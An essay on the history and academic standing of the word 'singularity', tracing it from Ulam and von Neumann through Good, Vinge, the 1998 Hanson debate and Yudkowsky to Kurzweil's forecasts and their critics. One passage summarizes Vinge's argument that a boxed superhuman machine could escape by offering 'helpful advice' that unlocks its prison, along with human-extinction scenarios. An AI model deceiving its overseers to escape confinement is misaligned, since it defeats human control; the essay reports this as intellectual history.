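# The Word "Singularity": Its Academic Standing and Its Link to Techno-Optimism

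## What the word means and who first used it

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technical progress, usually through machine intelligence, breaks with all earlier human history. Most people who expect one think that machines will exceed human intelligence and design even better machines, and that people will then be unable to foresee or control events. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function is undefined or goes to infinity. Two eminent mathematicians, Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, were the first to apply the word to human history. Even so, many AI researchers now find it embarrassing, and people often say it has lost its academic standing.

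We need to know whether "singularity" has lost academic standing before asking why. A term has standing when scholars use it to make their own claims in peer-reviewed papers, include it in survey questions and name institutes after it. "Singularity" has lost standing if scholars once did these things and then stopped, but it may never have had much. The philosopher David Chalmers noted in *The Singularity* (2010) that discussion of the idea had mostly taken place in internet forums, popular books and independent workshops, and he suspected that its speculative flavour had put academics off. Scholars may also drop the word but keep the ideas, since someone can think "singularity" is a bad name and still take self-improving machines seriously.

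### Ulam's report of a conversation

The earliest known use of the word for the human future is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician that the American Mathematical Society asked Ulam, a friend of 25 years, to write. Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Beyond that point, he adds, human affairs as people know them could not continue.

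Ulam mentions the conversation only in that sentence and gives no date for it. He does not quote von Neumann there, although he puts the sentence just before it, about the chance that people will lose their curiosity about science, in quotation marks as von Neumann's own words. The singularity sentence was already in the hurried first draft that Ulam posted to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study, at the end of December 1957. The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that Ulam asked what he should omit or add, and that Oppenheimer answered that he would not change a word. The link to von Neumann therefore rests on one friend's memory, and nobody can now tell which of the two men chose the term.

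Ulam and von Neumann would both have known the term's technical meaning. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Ulam may have meant the term exactly or only loosely. On the next page he uses a related term, writing that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function past the region where it is first known, and singularities obstruct it. Ulam then says that von Neumann was amazingly right about the events leading to the Second World War, but that after the war he wrongly expected another calamity almost at once. The passage reads as shop talk between mathematicians about technical change in general, and it does not mention intelligent machines.

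### What a singularity is in mathematics

An exponential curve has no singularity, although very fast growth is easily confused with one. Suppose the speed of computers doubles every two years. Starting from 1, the speed after *t* years is 2 raised to the power *t*/2, which is 32 after ten years and about a million billion after a century. The speed is finite on every date, and no date differs in kind from any other.

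Each doubling might instead take half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., never passes 4 years however many terms one adds, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the end of year four. At the moments of doubling, the speed equals 4/(4 − *t*), and at *t* = 4 this formula divides by zero.

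| Doublings completed | Speed (start = 1) | Date if every doubling takes two years | Date if each takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | year 2 | year 2 |
| 2 | 4 | year 4 | year 3 |
| 3 | 8 | year 6 | year 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | year 8 | year 3.75 |
| 10 | 1,024 | year 20 | year 3.996 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | year 40 | year 3.999996 |

The tenth doubling in the last column comes about a day and a half before the limit, and all later doublings happen in the time left.

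Chalmers calls the argument for these shortening doublings the speed explosion and traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In a compact version from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, the assumption is that designing a processor twice as fast takes two years of the designers' own time. If the designers are people, that is two calendar years. Once they are programs running on the processors they design, a doubling of speed lets them do two years of thinking in one calendar year. After the next doubling it takes six months, and the series above follows. Chalmers then supposes that each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. Both speed and intelligence would then pass every finite level within four years, a process that he thinks would "truly deserve the name".

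It could not literally happen. As Chalmers says, relativity and quantum mechanics set limits, and so does any finite supply of energy, so the argument supports at most a rapid climb to whatever physics allows. The example also assumes that every doubling takes the same two years of thought. If each one took twice as much thought as the last, the extra work would exactly cancel the extra speed, so doublings would keep arriving every two years and the arithmetic would no longer produce a singularity.

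### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea that most people now attach to the word "singularity" came from the British statistician I. J. Good, who did not use the word. In his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

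Good's argument depends only on each machine being able to design one more intelligent than itself, and doing so. It doesn't require processors to get faster, so Chalmers treats the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion as logically independent. Either could occur without the other, though they work well together. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He was an eminent academic, but according to Chalmers his article was largely unappreciated at the time, so the idea had little academic acceptance even before it was called the singularity.

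### Vinge's column and his NASA paper

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, put the word and the idea together. In a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a roughly 900-word column for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, which is the dictionary's earliest example. In his list of essays, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

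In the column Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a transition as impenetrable, he wrote, as the "knotted space-time" at the centre of a black hole, and people would no longer understand the world. He thought the prospect already troubled science fiction writers, since it ruled out realistic stories set among the stars. To set a story more than a century ahead, he argued, a writer needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back and keep the world intelligible. In physics the singularity is at the centre of a black hole, where the equations break down, while the event horizon is the boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing. Vinge used the term for the centre, though much of what he described is closer to the event horizon, and the view that people cannot predict what happens once smarter minds exist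 was later named after the horizon.

Ten years later he set the idea out at length at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. In the paper, which became known as "The Coming Technological Singularity", Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, gives four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- engineers may build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
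- large computer networks, together with their users, may wake up as a single superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers may become so close that the users count as superhuman;
- biologists may find ways to improve the human brain.

The first three depend largely on better hardware. Hardware had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades, so Vinge expected the event within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for the previous thirty. To keep his forecast from shifting as time passed, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He still thought the range reasonable in notes he added in 2003, which are included in a reprint in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013).

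Vinge argued for a sudden change by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but mostly at the pace of natural selection, which tests designs only in the real world. People can run the tests in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought machines that ran such tests even faster would differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals. He credited von Neumann with the word but thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," Vinge wrote. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody could properly absorb.

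Vinge's paper is a warning, though people who know it only by reputation may take it for a promise. Its subtitle is "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", and Vinge writes in the abstract that shortly after the breakthrough "the human era will be ended". He quotes Good's passage in full, including the proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it, and then complains that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. He writes that such a machine would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

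Vinge did not think that people could confine a superhuman machine either. He asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could plan for five years in less than three minutes of the masters' time, and would eventually come up with some "helpful advice" that incidentally unlocked the door. Even this prisoner had only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human mind sped up. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind, as a human mind differs from a dog's, and he doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after running at high speed for a thousand years. He thought building rules into the machine was no better, because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He expected bans to fail for the same reason, because each advance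 in automation gives such a large advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

Vinge wrote that things could get "pretty bad". He names the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility and doubts that it is the most frightening. Larger minds might keep human-equivalent ones as components, some of which would only process signals. He also describes a golden age, very long life and minds that can truly know one another. He recommends work on "intelligence amplification", or better partnerships of people and computers, as probably the easier route. He had hoped to show that this route was also safer, but he concludes only that it might give people more options, and he passes on a reviewer's worry that amplified individuals would form a sinister elite. In his 2003 notes, Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff over decades, for which people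 could plan, from a hard takeoff in a few hundred hours. The worst case he could think of was a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race between two states.

Vinge also described how he might be wrong. If brains do far more computing than most people supposed, or if the philosophers who deny that machines can think are right, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate hardware design. By the time of his 2003 notes, he thought the strongest argument against him was that programmers might never learn to organise the hardware they had. He half-jokingly proposed a law that software's effectiveness grows with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add only a fixed amount of effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what they can do.

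### The discussion of 1998

The first organised criticism came from people who liked the idea. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and thirteen did. Vinge answered each of them, and in September two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians mailing list, which was popular with transhumanists, who want people to use technology to exceed their biological limits. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) lists Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economist Hal Varian among those invited, but none of these four commented. This proves little, since people decline invitations for many reasons, but it fits Chalmers's remark that the subject was discussed mostly outside universities.

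Vinge had said that people could understand superhuman minds no better than goldfish understand people. Several commentators disagreed. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand humans because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas a mind with language and general reasoning can grasp the outline of minds quite unlike its own, though perhaps slowly. He added that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped clever people from thinking past a certain date. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later turned against the word "singularity" altogether, argued that if nothing about the world after a singularity were predictable, nobody would have any reason to try to steer towards a good one.

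Vinge conceded much in his replies. He admitted that he had no "killer argument", and although his intuition still favoured the strong claim, he had found Hanson's more level-headed picture increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. The conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath. He would firmly defend only the claim that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress before it. This is a much weaker and more believable claim than that of an impenetrable black hole.

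In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Hanson accepted the weaker claim, that human descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years, and wrote that nearly everyone would. Vinge expected about as much change within a few years of the first superhuman machine, and supported this only by an analogy with evolution. Hanson took the analogy to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and he tested this against economic history. Growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and it hardly changed in the twentieth century even though computers became vastly faster. In his original comment he had also attacked the assumption behind the four-year example. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades, but Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on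 a chip, had not sped up, because the design problems got harder as the engineers got better.

Hal Finney, another member of the list, answered that computers might so far have done too little of the world's thinking for any effect to show. This is a real gap in Hanson's evidence, which all comes from a time when people did the designing. Hanson replied that even if computers came to dominate the economy and kept growing at their current rate, output might double every two years, and he was not sure that this was fast enough for what Vinge described. Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, argued that the need for money, experiments and the cooperation of slow organisations would hold a superintelligence back, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Vinge still thought the transition would be very fast, but he hoped for a slow one, which he wrote would be "ever so much safer".

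Two of the commentators objected to the word itself. The novelist and physicist Gregory Benford remarked that a simple resistive term makes any singularity non-singular. A quantity in a physics equation may go to infinity, but adding friction that grows with it keeps it finite. Peter McCluskey thought the word's mathematical associations encouraged apocalyptic thinking, and he hoped it was not too late to rename the idea "the transcendence". Vinge agreed with both of them that nothing need become infinite. He told McCluskey that the suggestion of infinity, which he had never intended, was probably "the greatest weakness of the tag". He had meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. He liked "the transcendence" too, though he noted that it had religious associations of its own.

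Fifteen years after his column in *Omni*, Vinge, who had given the word its modern use, conceded that its plainest mathematical meaning was a mistake. Nobody in the exchange was hostile to the idea. The concession did not become widely known. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted a selection of the comments in an anthology of transhumanist writing, but neither Benford nor McCluskey is among its eight contributors.

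Yudkowsky had argued in his comment that the singularity was both good and practically inevitable. Vinge replied that he felt "great emotional resonance" with this view, and that the feeling should make him careful. He observed that many of the most successful ideologies had claimed that something was both good and bound to come, and that this combination persuades people whether or not either claim is true.

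Hanson had hoped that keeping everyone to Vinge's concept would give him a definite thesis to examine. He ended the debate disappointed, writing on 16 September that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean little more than that big changes will come when there are superhumans.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky made much the same complaint in a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He divided talk of the singularity into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

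| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up, and the recent past is a poor guide to how much to expect | Progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so one can date new technologies fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind and stranger than most science fiction | Predicting a smarter mind takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
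| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges up to superintelligence | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

The three core claims support one another, and a person can hold all of them and expect rapid, strange and self-reinforcing change. The strong claims, however, conflict. Yudkowsky's example is someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what the world will be like in 2099. That person contradicts the event horizon thesis, on which nobody can say anything about 2099, and also the intelligence explosion thesis, on which the old curve stops applying once the designers think at the speed of transistors. The two doubling schedules show how large the second disagreement is. Just before the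 end of year four, computers are almost four times as fast as at the start on the smooth curve, but more than a thousand times as fast on the other schedule. The intelligence explosion and event horizon theses also conflict, although Yudkowsky does not spell this out. The claim that machines will surge upward until they near the limits of physics predicts quite a lot about a world that nobody can predict on the event horizon thesis.

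Yudkowsky illustrates the strong event horizon claim with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To predict Deep Blue's individual moves, one would have to play as well as Deep Blue. But a spectator who cannot predict the moves can still be fairly confident about who will win, which is roughly the kind of knowledge that Hanson and Bostrom had defended in 1998.

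Yudkowsky regards the event horizon as the original meaning, which is correct for the 1983 column. The 1993 paper is harder to classify. Vinge based his dates on a steady hardware trend, as the accelerating change school does. He took the idea of an intelligence runaway from Good, and in one passage he calls it the essence of the singularity, though he had earlier said the same of superhumanity. He also kept the opaque wall of the event horizon school. Yudkowsky complained of people who mash the three schools into "Singularity paste", but Vinge had already done much of the mixing in the 1993 paper, the word's founding document.

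A fourth meaning, which he named apocalyptism, annoyed him more. It is the impression, picked up from a blog post about a newspaper article, that some crazy nerds expect an unspecified huge event and have made a religion of it. That sense contains no thesis to assess, and a researcher might well avoid the word for that reason alone. When Chalmers wrote about the subject in a philosophy journal three years later, he set aside both the loosest sense, in which rapid change has unpredictable results, and the strictest, in which something becomes infinite. He kept the word for Good's intelligence explosion, with or without a speed explosion. Most ordinary readers had met the word elsewhere. Chalmers credits Vinge's paper and one popular book with spreading it. The book, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), belongs to the school of accelerating change.

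## Ray Kurzweil's forecasts and the objections to them

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early speech-recognition systems, began charting technology trends in the 1970s. He had concluded that most inventions fail because they come at the wrong time, and he wanted to know what components would exist by the time he finished his own. He developed the charts into a theory of history, set out in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a long essay of 2001, *The Singularity Is Near* and a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Kurzweil gave critics much more to attack than Vinge, who had argued mainly from analogy, because he offered graphs, equations and dates.

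### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, starts from a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each machine, he calculates how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, and plots the result against the year. On the chart's logarithmic vertical scale, steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line, but Kurzweil's points curve upwards. By his reckoning, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He calls this double exponential growth, exponential growth whose rate also grows exponentially.

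Moore's law covers only the last part of the chart. Electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors came before integrated circuits. Kurzweil calls each of these five technologies a paradigm and says each follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a levelling off as the technology nears its limits. When one levels off, another takes over, and the chain of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He thought three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, were the obvious next step.

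Kurzweil explains the upward curve with two feedback loops. In the first, he assumes that the computing power a dollar buys, *V*, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, *W*, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power in use. This gives d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, whose solution is an ordinary exponential. In the second, a more useful technology attracts more money, so spending on computers also grows exponentially, at some rate *r*. The equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *k* exp(*rt*) *W*, and its solution, *W* = *W*₀ exp[(*k*/*r*)(exp(*rt*) − 1)], is a double exponential. Kurzweil's printed solution contains an error, since its exponent grows only as the square of time. The formula he fits to the data is a true double exponential, though, and like the other curves it is finite at every date.

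The feedback loops explain why growth might speed up while a technology still has room to improve, but not why a successor should be ready whenever an old technology stalls. Kurzweil says that human ingenuity and changing markets will keep supplying new methods, and points out that computing has changed paradigms at least four times. Those changes are some evidence for his claim, but four is a small number to support what he calls a law.

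He then extends the law from computers to all technology and to the biological evolution that preceded it. He claims that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. The arithmetic is roughly right. If the rate starts at 1 and doubles every ten years, the total over a century is (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years of progress, and slightly faster doubling would make up the difference. But while an engineer can measure calculations per second per dollar, nobody has a measure of progress in general that would show whether it had doubled.

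### From cheap computing to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil estimates that a brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. His fitted curve implies that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and the capacity of ten billion brains, his figure for the human race, around 2049. He says that large errors in the brain estimate would hardly matter, because growth is so fast that an error by a factor of 100 would move the date by only about six years.

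Kurzweil wrote that hardware alone would not produce intelligence. His main plan for the software was to copy the brain. He said scanners were improving exponentially, and he expected that by 2030 billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record every relevant connection. In the 2001 essay he also described a second route, which received much less attention. He expected computers to learn to read by the second decade of the century, after which people could have them read all the world's books, magazines and scientific journals.

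In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and machines that pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. A machine passes the test if judges who converse with it cannot tell it from a person. Kurzweil had already named 2029 as the year for this in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), an exchange with the Extropian philosopher who had taken part in the 1998 debate. There he also mentioned a bet on the forecast with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and put the singularity at around 2045.

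Kurzweil deliberately left sixteen years between the two dates because he thought that one machine at human level would not change human identity by itself, and that biotechnology, nanotechnology and brain science would need longer to mature. He estimated that the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on computers. If $1,000 buys the capacity of all human brains in the late 2040s, a year's spending would buy a billion times that capacity. A critical book chapter, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), quotes him as still promising that people will multiply their intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045 by merging with machines. He kept both dates in the 2024 book.

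Each step in this argument is less certain than the one before. Kurzweil measured the past price of computing, but he could only estimate the capacity of a brain. His date for the software is a forecast about neuroscience, and his choice of 2045 depends on his judgement of how much machine intelligence would count as a break in history.

### A merger to look forward to

Vinge described the singularity as a limit on what people could foresee, and probably the end of the human era. Kurzweil kept the word but changed both parts of its meaning. In 2001 he acknowledged the view that nobody could see past the event horizon, but replied that humans were capable enough of abstract thought to say meaningful things about life after it. In the 2005 book he defined the singularity as a future period in which technology would change so fast that it would transform human life irreversibly. He predicted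 that people would merge with their machines, "live as long as we want", and remain human in every way that mattered to him. When More spoke of the "remaining human future", Kurzweil objected because the phrase suggested that people would lose something.

Kurzweil calls this future neither utopian nor dystopian and admits that it will also give people more power to destroy, but most of what he describes in his opening chapter is welcome. Tiny robots reverse ageing and clean up pollution, and people choose new bodies in virtual reality. The change he describes is also gradual. In his notes *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge classed Kurzweil's book as "soft takeoff" and added that people might disagree about when such a transition began.

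The exchange with More shows how broad the meaning of "singularity" had become by 2002. More distinguished three senses: a wall beyond which nobody can predict anything, a runaway development of superintelligent machines in which people have no guaranteed place, and a surge into a posthuman era of agelessness and greater intelligence. He expected the surge, which he now counted as a kind of singularity, although four years earlier he had used "surge" as the alternative to "singularity". Kurzweil replied that his own equations implied at least a surge.

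Kurzweil and More disagreed less about dates than about certainty. More's guess was the middle of the century, but he would commit only to a range from 2020 to 2100. He did not think the outcome inevitable, and he worried about "Passive Singularitarians" who neglected their health because they expected technology to cure ageing in time. He also thought Kurzweil's curves described inventions better than their use. Companies had owned computers for decades before productivity rose noticeably in the mid-1990s, because they first had to reorganise their work. Kurzweil answered that people were adopting each new technology faster than the last, that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely affected the trends, and that stopping progress was "essentially impossible".

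The press mostly took up Kurzweil's sense. *The Singularity Is Near* was in its fourth printing by January 2006, when he told ACM Ubiquity (2006) that it had led Amazon's lists in science and philosophy. In *The Transhumanists*, Boyd Myers (2009) described the singularity to Forbes readers as the time when machine intelligence "melds with and surpasses human intelligence". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) called it "the melding of mind with machine". The scholar of religion Robert Geraci found such beliefs everywhere from Rolling Stone to US government reports. He adds in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that they had become credible enough for their supporters to set up Singularity University in California.

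This publicity put at least one person off. In an online discussion of *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, a reader recalled finding the singularity on a list of pseudosciences, looking it up, and dismissing the whole subject after seeing a page full of Kurzweil quotations and exponential graphs. The reader clearly rejected the word but not the idea, still believing that AI was achievable and would have profound effects. One anecdote cannot show how common this reaction was.

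### An exponential curve has no special point

An exponential curve drawn on ordinary axes seems to run flat, bend, and then shoot upwards. Kurzweil calls the bend the "knee of the curve" and wrote in 2005 that technology was just reaching it. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly pointed out that the bend depends on where the chart stops. If the chart runs ten years longer, the part that looked vertical looks flat, and a new vertical part appears at the end. Someone drawing the chart in 1800 could therefore have concluded that the singularity was about to arrive.

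Kelly also used the blogger Kevin Drum's extension of one of Kurzweil's charts, "Countdown to Singularity". The chart plots the time between major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, against how long ago they happened, both on logarithmic scales. Drum continued the line to the present, which seemed to put the singularity at that moment.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called the extension "utterly invalid", and he was right. A line at 45 degrees on such a chart means that the gap to the next event is always the same share of the time left before the present, as with events 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years ago. Continuing that pattern puts infinitely many events before the day the chart was drawn, whatever day that was. This also means that the chart cannot date anything in the future, despite its title. Kurzweil accepted this, saying that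 the chart's only purpose was to show that change had accelerated.

Kurzweil also agreed that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity is "not a discrete event". He defended the forecast by pointing to the history of the internet. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the network grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, but its growth from 10 million to 80 million changed the world, even though the curve had the same shape. This is a good reply, but the later years were special because of the number of people online, which has nothing to do with the shape of the curve. Machines may likewise overtake the human brain on a perfectly smooth curve. Kelly's objection doesn't challenge that forecast, but it removes a reason for calling it a singularity. Kurzweil said that he had always meant the event horizon of a black hole, not infinity.

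The historian Michael Bess made a related complaint. In the 2005 book Kurzweil says that the world will make twenty years of progress in the fourteen years to 2014, and another twenty in the next seven. Bess, in *Appendix L*, asks where this ends and finds it absurd if taken literally. If the time kept halving, the series 14 + 7 + 3.5 + ... would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028. Kurzweil's wording suggested this series to a careful reader, but his rule that the rate of progress doubles every decade does not imply it. Under that rule, the first four blocks of twenty years take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the total time grows without limit.

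A small change to Kurzweil's assumptions would make computing power infinite at a finite date. In 1999 the roboticist Hans Moravec told him that independent inventions multiply one another's effects, so computing power should grow exponentially with knowledge (*W*) rather than in proportion to it. The equation then becomes d*W*/d*t* = exp(*W*), which reaches infinity much as in the example of the shortening doublings. The two men agreed that this was too optimistic and Kurzweil's original assumption too pessimistic. Kurzweil then found that if resources also rise in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows as the square of knowledge, which also gives infinity at a finite date. He reasonably concluded that "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions" determines whether the model reaches infinity or only grows very fast. Moravec's curve looks much like an exponential for a while,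 so past data cannot easily settle which assumption is right.

### Chosen milestones and S-curves

One objection to Kurzweil's longest charts is that he may have chosen the events to fit the line. He answered this in 2005 by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and all of them showed the same acceleration. This addresses his own bias, but every compiler is likely to share another one. People know recent history in more detail than the remote past, so almost any list of important events will get denser towards the present.

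Two of the fifteen lists came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who also merged the entries into 28 clusters that Kurzweil used as a further check. Modis nevertheless became Kurzweil's most persistent critic. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find that the two disagree mainly about the shape of the curve. Modis holds that anything that grows under competition has a natural limit, so the history of progress may be one large S-curve, with the present near the middle. Kurzweil says they differ only over how long the curve will take to level off.

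Early data cannot show whether growth is exponential or follows an S-curve. The standard S-curve, the logistic, is almost identical to an exponential when far below its ceiling. The two differ by about 1 per cent at a hundredth of the ceiling and by about 11 per cent at a tenth. The gap becomes obvious only near the halfway point. Modis is surely right that growth must stop somewhere, and Kurzweil grants this, but the point counts against a date such as 2029 only if we know where the ceiling is. Ceilings are hard to estimate, as Modis's own record shows. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent, whereas Fisher and Severini put use in the United States at about 92 per cent and still rising.

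Markoff (2016) wrote in the New York Times that the singularity rested on Moore's law, which seemed about to stall. Kurzweil had predicted such a stall fifteen years earlier, so it did not refute him. However, the sixth paradigm, which he predicted would then sustain the growth in computing power, did not arrive in the form he expected. AI laboratories still use silicon chips, and they have increased their computing power by designing the chips for parallel work and buying enormous numbers of them.

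### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in Technology Review. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. To get the software, they argued, researchers must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these likely by 2045. They also argued that science does not speed up as chips do, because the more researchers learn about the brain, the more variation they find and the harder the next step becomes. They called this the complexity brake. They did not rule out a singularity, but *Existential risk from AI* quotes them as expecting it to be "a very long time coming".

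In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he mocked, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. He argued, as he also had against Kelly, that the genome contains the brain's design and holds only 30 to 100 million bytes after compression, so the design must be far simpler than the connections that grow from it. He also often recalled the biochemists of 1990 who had spent a year on one ten-thousandth of the human genome and assumed that the rest would take a century, but whose field finished within fifteen years because its tools improved.

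Kurzweil's genome argument proves less than he wanted, because a short set of instructions can still be very hard to work out from the finished product. Neuroscientists in 2026 cannot yet explain how a human brain thinks, so Allen and Greaves were closer to the truth about the state of brain science. But their conclusion has held up poorly, because AI researchers went ahead without that explanation and trained large networks on text. This approach comes close to the third of Allen and Greaves's routes and to the neglected passage in Kurzweil's essay about machines that read the world's literature.

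Scientific progress may still be getting harder to sustain. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", which found that research productivity halves about every thirteen years. The AI researcher Chollet argued in *The Singularity is not coming* that scientific progress is linear although the number of scientists grows exponentially, and that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate. Laboratories have so far kept progress going by spending more, which hides the difficulty without removing it. AI systems that do research themselves could hide it for longer or overcome it, and it is too early to know which.

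Another limit on progress applies after the inventions arrive. A blog series from CITP, Princeton's information technology policy centre, pointed out that a ten-billion-fold improvement in computing had not made anyone ten billion times happier. People value computing for what it does for things like health, and each further doubling helps less with these. This objection has held up well, as has More's similar point about how slowly companies move.

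### Hofstadter's mixed verdict

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, took Kurzweil seriously without agreeing with him. He spoke just after Kurzweil at a 2006 meeting on the singularity, and *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a blog report of the meeting, counted him among the "less hostile skeptics". In a 2007 interview with American Scientist, Hofstadter said the books of Kurzweil and Moravec mixed good ideas with rubbish so closely that one could hardly separate them.

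Hofstadter resisted Kurzweil's forecast partly because he doubted how much people can understand. Kurzweil quotes him as wondering whether human brains, like a giraffe's, might be too weak to understand themselves, and replies that researchers have already modelled parts of the brain successfully. Hofstadter also dreaded the future Kurzweil described. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008), he said that it would "spell the end of human life" and that he preferred computers to stay very stupid. His dread is no reason to think the forecast is false. By 2023 language models had changed his mind about the timing, and he said publicly that AI now terrified him.

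The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took a different position in *The Singularity Is Far*. He agreed with Kurzweil's ethics, and would even welcome machines that argued for their rights with wit and originality, but he did not share Kurzweil's technological optimism. Both men treated whether the singularity would happen and whether it would be good as separate questions, which is harder to do when using the word as Kurzweil does.

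### Long trends as evidence

The American historian Henry Adams extended a curve of progress to infinity before Kurzweil did, as Fisher and Severini of Georgetown University's government department recall. In 1904 Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" modelled on the doubling rate of coal extraction, and he later applied it to thought. He wrongly predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

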